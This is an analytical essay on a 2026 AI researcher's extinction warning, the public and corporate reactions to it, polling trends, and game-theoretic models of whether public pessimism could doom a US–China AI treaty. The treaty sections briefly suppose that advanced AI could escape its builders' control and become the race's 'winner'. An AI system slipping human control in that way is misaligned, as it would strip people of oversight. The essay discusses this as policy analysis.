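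Safety groups also helped spread Coxon's statements. The Hindustan Times article reports that he decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly spread what he said. Some of the groups involved have funders with ties to effective altruism. Lambert adds that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and he suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked for their help. The same day, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast.

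Some supporters of faster development see a plot to bring in regulations that favour the biggest companies. Lambert, who does not side with the safety groups on extinction, disagrees. He calls it "opportunistic media coordination" and thinks nobody involved knew how far the posts would travel. Such groups had presumably publicised earlier warnings, with much less success. Kuran's theory allows for organisers, so their involvement isn't evidence against a preference cascade. However, it makes the number of reposts poor evidence of how many people had independently reached the same view.

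### Copying and exaggeration

People can also join in because they take other people's statements as evidence. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people who do this can all end up wrong, through a process they called an informational cascade.

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to warn the public about a danger that has a 50 per cent chance of being real. Each has studied the question alone and has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Each can see what earlier researchers decided but not what they found. The first follows her own finding. The second also follows her own, even if it contradicts the first researcher's decision, because the evidence is then evenly balanced.

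If the first two researchers both warn, the third should warn too, even if her own study found no danger, because two findings outweigh one. The fourth knows that she would have warned regardless, so he learns nothing from her warning and is in the same position. He warns too, as does everyone after him. A thousand researchers may eventually agree, but the public has still learned of only two findings.

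The first two researchers are both right with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If they disagree, the next two start afresh. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is therefore

0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.31

Nearly a third of these unanimous groups are wrong. They can be wrong in either direction, because two early researchers who find no danger will silence the rest as effectively as two who find danger.

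Later speakers in a preference cascade add information because they reveal what they already thought, rather than setting it aside as they would in an informational cascade. The employees who answered Coxon mostly did not seem to be copying him. Wolfe replied to Hubinger's post but declined to adopt Hubinger's figure or give one for extinction. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Turner said that preventing such a catastrophe had been his day job.

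But these people had worked in the same few companies and talked to each other for years. If they influenced one another in private, long before September, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. Lambert, who suspects something similar, says people at the laboratories, especially Anthropic, operate with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts, though he accepts that many sincerely share Coxon's fears. He considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing.

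In 1999 Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a society can exaggerate a danger through what they called an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, so news coverage of a danger makes it seem more probable, which creates demand for more coverage. Once most people sound worried, sceptics risk looking callous, so they keep quiet or pretend to be worried too. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built over a chemical dump. They argued that public alarm there in the late 1970s went far beyond the evidence of harm.

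Preference falsification can hide doubt about extinction risk as well as fear of it. A worried researcher in 2021 and an unworried one at Anthropic in September 2026 might have kept quiet for the same reason. A confidential survey of employees would show whether they are more or less worried than they say publicly.

Some coverage of Coxon's resignation slightly exaggerated what he and Hubinger had said. Coxon gave the end of the decade as a date without attaching a probability to it, while Hubinger estimated a probability of more than 10 per cent over the next ten years. Times Higher Education credited Coxon with warning of a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the decade, and paddo likewise changed the period of Hubinger's estimate to "this decade". The combined claim is more alarming than either original, and apparently neither man had made it.

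### Replies from Nvidia and two governments

Some doubters spoke publicly. According to the Hindustan Times, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, praised Coxon's bravery but doubted his forecasts and thought predicting armageddon was irresponsible. The Chinese government dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Donald Trump said the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. He also called the fears a hoax, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*.

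Huang sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so he clearly benefits if those companies don't slow down. That doesn't make him wrong about the forecasts. Trump's answer matters more for the Overton window, because he had heard the warning and so had everyone around him. Common knowledge that experts are afraid makes a slowdown easier to propose, but a president can still refuse it, as Trump did, citing competition with China.

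Other politicians went further. Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to agree on a pause with Xi Jinping. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a Washington forum where Sanders and Steve Bannon, who had both already opposed superintelligence, were the main speakers. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had rules. António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, called for the race to slow down and said the world could not ignore concerns from people at the front line of AI development.

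Guterres cited the insiders' warnings in support of a slowdown. His doing so would be stronger evidence for the theory if he had previously avoided the idea, and the same is true of Van Hollen.

### What the polls show

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled Americans between 24 and 28 September. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Without earlier figures for comparison, these results look like a reaction to that month's frightening events.

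Several polls provide earlier figures. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey, and YouGov (2026) asked about AI's pace in May. Quinnipiac University has asked since 2025 whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the question for September. In 2023 YouGov asked people how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares those answers with recent ones.

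| Opinion | Before the resignation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too fast or too quickly | 63% (Pew Research Center, February 2026); 71% (YouGov, May 2026) | 64% (AP-NORC, September 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) and 55% (March 2026) (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity: liberals | 42% (YouGov, 2023) | 61% (YouGov, September 2026) |
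| Concerned that AI will end humanity: conservatives | 45% (YouGov, 2023) | 44% (YouGov, September 2026) |

Americans were no more likely to call the pace too fast after the resignation than before it. The comparison is imperfect because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of its three answers. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75 per cent chose "too quickly" (63 per cent of all respondents out of 84 per cent), so the September figure is, if anything, lower.

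Quinnipiac's question is better for this purpose because the same pollster asked it each time. The increase came before March 2026, several months earlier than the Hugging Face incident. This partly supports Lambert, who said the public was already primed, but it suggests that the events he lists did not prime it.

The national totals may hide a growing division between the parties. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports figures of 76 and 54 per cent from the AP-NORC poll. Two pollsters asking different questions can easily differ by several points, but Republicans may have been following Trump, and YouGov's longer comparison also shows concern rising only among liberals.

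Headlines about extinction need careful reading. A poll for Politico on 13–15 September produced the widely repeated claim that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), that figure combines the 17 per cent who thought it almost certain, the 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and the 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. The poll also found that 48 per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted to continue. A year earlier, Android Central (2025) had reported that most Americans expected AI to destroy humanity one day, but 61 per cent of respondents in the poll behind that report also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

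How much people cared may have changed in September. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Asking voters again about their most important issues would reveal more about Coxon's effect on the public than asking again whether AI is moving too fast.

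In 2023, when 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI down, the idea was "practically taboo" within the technology industry, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Three years later, public opinion on the question had hardly changed, but the heads of the leading companies were now saying that they wanted a slowdown too.

### What the companies did

In his essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic could keep that promise on its own, but the rest of Amodei's plan needed other people's cooperation. He wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress,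 with the American government's help, and he ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty.

Altman said pacing did not mean stopping, only that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Neither he nor Amodei appears to have said how much slower. Still, both had gone further than in May 2023, when they signed the extinction statement without offering to slow down.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected to letting a few powerful laboratories in one country set the limits, especially with exemptions from antitrust law. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said the arrangement for outside evaluators would remain voluntary and under company control until the companies' commitments were firm and public.

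Soon afterward, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns and postponed its stock-market listing. Major AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House providing for internal and external reviews. It is hard to credit Coxon with much of this, because OpenAI had its own incidents to worry about and might have delayed a model it had doubts about regardless of what a competitor's former employee wrote.

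The companies kept competing. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and Amodei used his speech to defend the company's commitment to adjust the pace of training and releases to what was safe, as Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reports. Three days later Alexandr Wang called on the whole industry to change course but named no specific changes. A few hours before Wang's essay appeared, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that the laboratories set common limits on development, based on how well researchers could understand and supervise their models. His proposal came ten weeks after the chief executives had agreed that AI should slow down.

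## How public pessimism about treaties could fulfil itself

Even if the leading American AI companies agreed on common limits, developers in other countries could carry on as before, so a lasting slowdown would probably need a treaty, above all between the United States and China. People who fear AI often say that such a treaty is impossible. If public statements can encourage others to act, saying publicly that governments will never cooperate might discourage them from trying, and the treaty would then fail partly because everyone expected it to.

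### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this pattern with an imaginary bank. The bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens more depositors, and the bank becomes insolvent. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit. He also wrote that when two countries' representatives believe war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's moves with more weapons, and these preparations help to bring the war about.

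By Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that is false at first but causes the behaviour that makes it true. Correctly predicting that an insolvent bank will fail doesn't qualify. Afterwards, though, someone whose false rumour caused a bank to fail can also cite the failure as proof of being right. Merton called the result a "reign of error".

Applied to an AI treaty, the argument has five steps:

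1. Two governments would each restrain their AI companies if they expected the other to do the same.
2. Respected people say in public that no treaty could work.
3. Each government lowers its estimate of the chance that the other will restrain itself, and knows that the other has heard the same forecast.
4. When the estimate falls far enough, each government decides to race.
5. Each sees the other racing, and the forecast looks right.

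### Two governments

Whether the steps follow depends on what each government gains and loses. Suppose one government's results are as follows, with higher numbers better, and that the other government faces the same choice. (The numbers are invented.)

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game. Each government does best if both restrain, but restraining alone is the worst result of all. Let *p* be the chance that the other government restrains. Restraining is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraining is better when

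4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 2/3

If both governments put the chance that the other will restrain at 0.7, restraining is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so they restrain. If a public statement lowers the shared estimate to 0.6, restraining is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85, or from 0.5 to 0.4, would not change their choice. A government with no idea what the other will do puts the chance at one half, so it races even if pessimists haven't persuaded it of anything.

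The estimate of 0.7 might reflect doubt about who is in charge of the other government, since two governments that would both restrain at 0.7 could otherwise be certain of each other. Suppose each government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is run by people who would race regardless. Governments that are willing to cooperate then do so, and the chance that both restrain is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. If the forecaster convinces everyone that the chance of such people being in charge is 40 per cent, even the willing governments race and the chance that both restrain falls to zero, although he claimed only that each government was slightly less likely to be willing than people had thought.

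If the true figure was still 30 per cent, the forecast is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. But even an accurate forecast can do harm. If willing governments had kept their belief at 0.7, they would have restrained themselves and received 2.4 on average. After hearing the accurate forecast, they all race and receive 2.

### When racing always pays

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would gain permanent military dominance. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. Even a government that is certain the other will restrain itself does better by racing. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both restrained themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither pessimism nor optimism can change what governments decide in it.

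Some officials talk as if they were in this second game. Lawfare quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned AI has goals that do not quite match those of its users. If a government thinks moving too slowly is the greater risk whatever its rival does, researchers who doubt that a treaty is possible are merely describing its position.

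An observer who sees two governments racing can't tell which game they are in, because both games can end in a race. Merton had better evidence for his main example. White trade unionists in the United States excluded black workers because they considered them strikebreakers. Merton argued that many black workers took strikebreaking jobs because the unions and many employers shut them out of other work. He pointed out that black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit black workers. Nobody can compare several AI races in this way. The closest substitute would be to ask officials in both countries, in confidence, what they would do if they were sure the other side would hold back.

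### Inspections

A treaty with inspections could end the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a government that races while the other complies has an even chance of being caught and punished with sanctions that lower its payoff by 4. The expected penalty is 2, which brings the payoff from racing alone back down to 3. If both race, the treaty has collapsed and nobody imposes sanctions, so each still gets 2. These are the payoffs of the first game, in which both governments will restrain themselves if each is confident enough that the other will too.

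With an expected penalty of *k*, restraining pays when

*p* > 2 / (1 + *k*)

A penalty of 1 or less is too weak to help. With a penalty of 2, governments need two-thirds confidence in each other to keep to an agreement. With a penalty of 3 they need one half, and with a penalty of 5 they need one third. Better inspections therefore make an agreement less vulnerable to pessimistic talk, because they lower the confidence governments need.

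Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes much the same argument without the algebra. Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the risk group of an international body that fights money laundering, writes that perfect verification is impossible, and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is in each side's interest. She suggests that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which work to slow or stop when they appear.

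Governments have to pay for inspection methods years before a treaty exists. Suppose this preparation costs each government 0.5, and moving from a race to joint restraint is worth 2. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance that a treaty follows is above 0.25. If experts convince officials that the chance is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the officials spend the money on something else. Ten years later, a new government finds that it could not detect cheating because the methods were never developed, and concludes that the experts were right.

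Pessimism can therefore do harm even in a prisoner's dilemma, where it has no effect on the immediate decision to race. For this slower route, it's enough that a funding body turns down a proposal or a doctoral student chooses a more promising subject, even if no president is swayed.

### Why a public forecast carries so much weight

An outsider's public forecast might influence governments even though they have their own analysts. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that sensible people can give a public forecast more weight than an equally reliable private one.

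In their model, each person wants to match her action to the true state of the world and also to stay close to what everyone else does. The weight she gives to the second aim is *r*, a number between 0 and 1. Her best action is

*a* = (1 − *r*) × (her estimate of the truth) + *r* × (her estimate of the average action)

She has a private signal, which nobody else sees, and a public signal, which everyone sees. If the two are equally precise, her best estimate of the truth is halfway between them. But the public signal is also her best clue to what other people will do, because they have all seen it and are wondering the same thing about her. She therefore gives it a weight of

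1 / (2 − *r*)

in choosing her action. This is one half if she doesn't care what others do, two-thirds if *r* is 0.5, and five-sixths if *r* is 0.8.

Suppose officials in both capitals each choose how much effort to put into a treaty, from 0 to 1, and want their effort to match the treaty's chances. One official's analysts put the chance at 0.8, and a famous scientist tells the newspapers it is 0.6. If the official considers them equally reliable, she believes the chance is 0.7. But if *r*, the weight she puts on matching her counterparts' effort, is 0.8, her effort is only about 0.63, because she expects them to have read the newspapers. Morris and Shin stress that this overreaction involves no wishful thinking or irrationality. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found more generally that actions respond more strongly to public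 information when people want to do what others do.

The result explains why a public forecast has so much influence, but it doesn't show that the forecast fulfils itself. In the model the truth is fixed, as it is with Halley's comet, so no forecast can alter it. A forecast can fulfil itself only if the effort also affects the treaty's chances, as in the inspections example.

Morris and Shin concluded that better public information can sometimes leave everyone worse off, because people rely on it so heavily that they magnify its errors. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, countered that their model favours transparency. Their equations mostly support him. Making a public forecast more precise does harm only if it is less than an eighth as precise as people's private information, and a forecast as precise as the private information is always better than none. But Morris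 and Shin measure welfare only by how closely actions match the truth. In the game between two governments, cooperation has a value of its own, and an accurate forecast can destroy that value.

By this reasoning, the forecasters to worry about are those who are famous but poorly informed. Morris and Shin make a similar point about central bankers, who know their own intentions very well but may have no special insight into the right level of share prices. Markets react to their opinions about both. A pioneer of neural networks likewise knows a great deal about AI but perhaps very little about which treaties the Chinese leadership would sign.

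### Who calls a treaty unrealistic

Suppose three people tell a journalist that an AI treaty is unrealistic. The first has studied the question and sincerely doubts a treaty could work. The second wants a treaty and privately believes it has a fair chance, but she calls it unrealistic because she thinks serious people talk that way. The third sells equipment to companies racing to build AI and would lose money if they stopped.

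Only the woman who wants a treaty is falsifying a preference. In Kuran's terms, she gives up some integrity to protect her reputation. The sincere doubter means what he says. The seller may dishonestly exaggerate the obstacles, but he opposes a treaty in private as well as in public.

Their statements can have the same effect on a government that believes them, but different things would change what they say. An open letter from respected people who think a treaty is possible could let the woman say what she thinks. The doubter needs evidence, such as a successful trial of an inspection method. Neither the letter nor the evidence is likely to change what the seller says, but listeners who know his interests can discount it.

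If many people behave like the woman, widespread pessimism is weak evidence of what people believe. Suppose half of a government's advisers consider a treaty unrealistic and all of them say so, while four-fifths of the others say so too in order to sound serious. When a minister hears an adviser call a treaty unrealistic, the chance that he means it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 per cent, barely higher than the 50 per cent chance before he spoke. The result is pluralistic ignorance about whether a treaty is feasible, rather than about the danger of AI, because a minister who takes her advisers at their word will think nine in ten of them doubt the treaty when only half do.

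It can be hard to tell whether people who gain from an AI race believe their own warnings about it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake in the contest with China. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He gains from the race, but someone who sincerely believed his forecast would also invest on the basis of it. The same article, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

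### Grace's objections to giving up

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, has made the fullest argument against assuming that a slowdown is impossible. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained of a double standard among people who feared extinction. She wrote that they had spent about fifteen years on the enormously ambitious task of designing a perfectly benevolent superintelligence. When this proved too hard, they dismissed the idea of getting others not to build a dangerous one, because it would require coordinating many people.

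She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on slowing AI, and suggested several reasons for it. People who admire technology dislike siding with Luddites, and many find it unpleasant to obstruct other people's projects. Some hear "slow down AI" and think of sabotage instead of options such as lobbying companies to agree on when to pause. She also described a "can't do attitude", in which people look for reasons a plan will fail instead of ways to make it work.

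Most of her account fits sincere doubt better than a hidden wish for a slowdown, although a taboo is what one would expect if people were hiding such a wish. People gave her these reasons in conversation over many months, and some were friends. She had the impression that they moved towards her view as she argued with them. Someone who privately favoured a slowdown would have had little reason to conceal this from a sympathetic friend, and wouldn't have needed persuading.

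As evidence that restraint is possible, Grace lists technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, geoengineering and the genetic modification of people. Many countries restrict human cloning without a negotiated joint agreement, though cloning might make them more competitive. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Grace also notes that coordination doesn't always require a treaty, since people often hold back because an action is against their interests or because others would disapprove. However, most of her examples did not offer governments the prospect of military dominance, which some people expect from AI. The closest are nuclear and biological weapons, also on her list, and several countries built nuclear weapons anyway.

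She also questioned whether AI is an arms race at all. In her version of an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other, so each side is better off building whatever the other does. She then added a 50 per cent chance that building AI destroys everything both sides have. A side that builds alone now has an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11. The average results for one side are:

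| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each side now wants to do whatever the other does, as in the game of restraint and racing. Grace used the example to show that a race is not inevitable. But cooperation can also be fragile, because with these numbers a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 80 per cent likely to hold back too.

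In 2026 Grace returned to the subject in two short posts. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she argued that people confuse racing with having a reason to race. She compared AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A rival city's decision to take in its horse does not prove that taking one in is wise. She objected that people use the race story both to justify imposing risks on others and to excuse giving up on coordination, since the story assumes that the other players will never stop.

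Five days later, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what prevented Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing on a mutual pause. All four had said that AI was dangerous, and she thought they had the money, skill and connections to win over the other people they would need. Those people include the leader of China, and she asked whether the problem was that none of the four had his phone number or that they had nothing he wanted.

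Her questions are useful because people can say "coordination is hard" to avoid naming a particular difficulty. But some of the questions have answers. Company heads depend on investors who expect growth, and they cannot promise how a government will behave. Events since April have also partly tested her idea. Altman, Amodei and Musk all backed a slowdown in September, yet ten weeks later OpenAI's chief scientist was still only proposing common limits. Unwillingness to call a slowdown desirable was evidently not the only obstacle.

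Grace did not claim that any particular plan would succeed. In 2022 she wrote that she was undecided about whether trying to slow AI in the near term was a good idea, and that her main point was that people should think about it.

### Talk of a race

The claim that a treaty is impossible is closely related to the claim that countries are in a race, since a rival determined to win will not sign. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of talking about a race separately from the risks of an actual race. They considered dangers such as developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also discussed how researchers could respond, and how people might describe developing powerful AI in ways that encourage collaboration. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that "beliefs matter"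 to whether a race for general AI begins, and put rhetoric first on a list of things to work on immediately.

In Transformer, one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors argues that Americans have misread China. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan mentions general AI only cautiously. If this is right, the belief that China is racing for superintelligence was false at first, as Merton's definition requires. But a government can pursue a goal without publishing it, and the heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI.

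The article also contains slight evidence that talk of a race weakens the people abroad who would support an agreement. In July 2025 the researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. If others had the same experience, the plan made Chinese restraint less likely as well as lowering American estimates of it. However, this is a single remark, reported second-hand.

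*Why AGI Is Not Like Climate Change* (2025) makes the opposing case. It argues that overfishing and pollution start as prisoner's dilemmas but become assurance games as the damage accumulates, because there is less left to gain by cheating. It argues that an AI race doesn't improve in this way, because using AI does not exhaust it, the first to build superintelligence may win permanently, and neither side can easily see how far ahead or how careless the other is. Nuclear deterrence is not a good model either, since a country that loses the race may be unable to retaliate.

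Even so, this essay, like Grace, argues that the game is driven by what decision-makers believe about the prize, whether or not those beliefs are true. If both sides came to think that whoever wins will probably lose control of what it builds, the dilemma would turn into an assurance game. To bring this about, the essay proposes monitoring computing power and demonstrating failures of AI systems. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace had likewise suggested that the winner of the race "may be advanced AI itself".

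### Objections

Governments may ignore what researchers say about treaties. Hardly anything is known about how such remarks affect officials, and a president who calls warnings about AI a hoax won't change his policy because a professor is pessimistic about diplomacy. But this objection gives equal reason to doubt that open letters change policy, unless officials respond differently to the two. They might, because an official who hears that a treaty is hopeless has an excuse to do nothing, which is easier than acting on a warning. Pessimism also seems more likely to influence the people who fund and develop inspection methods, who follow the field, than heads of government.

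Gloomy forecasts can also spur people to prevent what they predict. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", because the forecast destroys itself. One example is the students in Hong Kong who became more likely to march after learning that fewer classmates planned to go. People who hear that there will be no treaty unless campaigners work much harder may well work harder, but they have no reason to if they hear that no treaty is possible. Much of the effect may therefore depend on whether pessimists say that a treaty is still possible.

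Alarm about AI itself works differently from pessimism about treaties, as a change to Grace's example shows. She admits that her numbers are made up and that extinction would cost far more than ten times as much as building AI. Suppose it costs 100 instead of 10, and let *d* be the chance that building AI destroys everything. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the other side holds back is above

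(9 − 10*d*) / 100*d*

| Chance that building AI destroys everything | Confidence in the other side needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 80% |
| 18% | 40% |
| 50% | 8% |

If the risk of extinction is 5 per cent, the typical answer in AI Impacts' surveys before 2024, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 18 per cent, close to the average answer in the December 2024 survey, each government needs only 40 per cent confidence that the other will hold back before doing so itself. These results depend on invented payoffs and on both governments sharing the estimate. If officials believe an expert who says that AI will probably kill everyone, they need less trust in the other side before they hold back, but if they also believe the expert's claim that no treaty can stop it, they will trust the other side less.

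False optimism can also do harm. Suppose each government is only 40 per cent likely to be willing to cooperate, but an optimistic statement convinces everyone that the figure is 70 per cent. Willing governments then restrain, and six times in ten the other side races and they get nothing. Their average in the first game is 1.6, less than the 2 they would have got if everyone had raced. If the true figure is between one half and two-thirds, willing governments do better when somebody deceives them. But a forecaster can't know the figure that precisely, and officials who discover the deception will distrust later forecasts, including accurate ones. They may also distrust each other more after one side has restrained alone.

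Pessimists can also save people from working on plans that will fail. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI, but it also proposes other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Wagman writes in her title that the United States and China will never trust each other, but her article is about how they can coordinate without trust.

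A researcher who doubts that a treaty would work can say so without adding to the problem if she also says whether she would support one and what would have to change. If her doubt is about inspections, officials then know what to spend money on. They also know that she would support a treaty if inspections were reliable, which they could not tell if she had only called it "unrealistic".

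## What was said about AI treaties from 2022 to 2026

The most famous declaration of hopelessness about AI was more about research than treaties. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, announced the institute's new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. He considered survival unattainable and said people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Some readers took this for an April Fools' joke, but a commenter later explained, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that only the post's title and one answer at the end were jokes.

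Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns the same credit however small they are. He was not telling people to stop working. If the odds are 1 to 1,000, one doubling raises the chance of survival only from about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, but ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes survival slightly more likely than not. He advised readers not to get their hopes up about this.

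In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a forum user called landfish accepted the strategy but found the name depressing. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A losing player works out which cards could still save her, her "outs", and plays so that she can win if she draws one. He worried that Yudkowsky's framing would discourage people from even looking for good plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of every plan failing had hurt their motivation, though landfish did not know how common this was. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* interprets Yudkowsky's post as a way to keep people from giving up on research because nothing they did had a decent chance of working.

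The discouraged researcher is a single second-hand case, but it shows how pessimism could do harm even if no government heard it. Optimism had critics too. One commenter replied to landfish that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people with rash plans could outweigh those with good ones.

Yudkowsky himself did not give up, and by March 2023 he was calling for a worldwide moratorium on new large models. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, reported that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time and had made public communication and policy change its top priority. Despair about research can be a reason to seek a treaty, because if nobody can make superintelligence safe, the remaining option is to stop people from building it. But people who despaired and left the field would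 have had little reason to announce it.

### Why the sceptics expected no treaty

Later sceptics addressed international agreements directly. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, considers binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" at present. It argues that the United States has no reason to restrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. International bodies such as the United Nations cannot enforce an agreement and tend to settle for whatever every member will accept.

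Governments also know much less about AI than the companies they would have to supervise. Chatham House notes that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week. An agreement also needs some shared assessment of the danger, and countries increasingly disagree about which evidence to believe.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht disputes that governments face a coordination problem at all. He argues that no major AI power has much incentive to advance a deal the others could accept. The United States, in his view, wants nothing from other countries on AI regulation. He also thinks diplomacy is too slow, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for and what is dangerous about it. By the time negotiators finish, their leaders may care about something else.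 The EU's AI Act, for example, began as a technical law about consumer markets and almost failed once AI became politically important.

If Leicht is right about incentives, pessimism isn't preventing a treaty, and open letters from optimists wouldn't produce one. But he expects incentives to change. Good arguments for ending the naval arms race achieved nothing until Britain could no longer afford it, and in 1922 the naval powers signed a treaty limiting their fleets. He wants researchers to prepare short proposals that leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting. Chatham House likewise expects progress after a disaster, as happened with nuclear safety after Chernobyl, and urges governments to prepare.

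Leicht and Chatham House are both pessimistic about preventing a crisis by treaty, but neither recommends doing nothing. Leicht's advice could still reduce the chances of a preventive treaty, because he wants most work on international AI governance to move to measures for after a shock. A foundation that followed his advice would fund less work on prevention. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two assessments are probably not independent. Chatham House cites Leicht on a related point, and its explanation of why inspections are unacceptable closely resembles his.

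In September 2026, experts made more specific predictions because Trump was about to receive Xi Jinping in Washington. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that neither leader seemed interested in a slowdown. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, thought a slowdown was possible in theory but called the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic". The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was more guarded, adding in its headline, "Don't count them out either."

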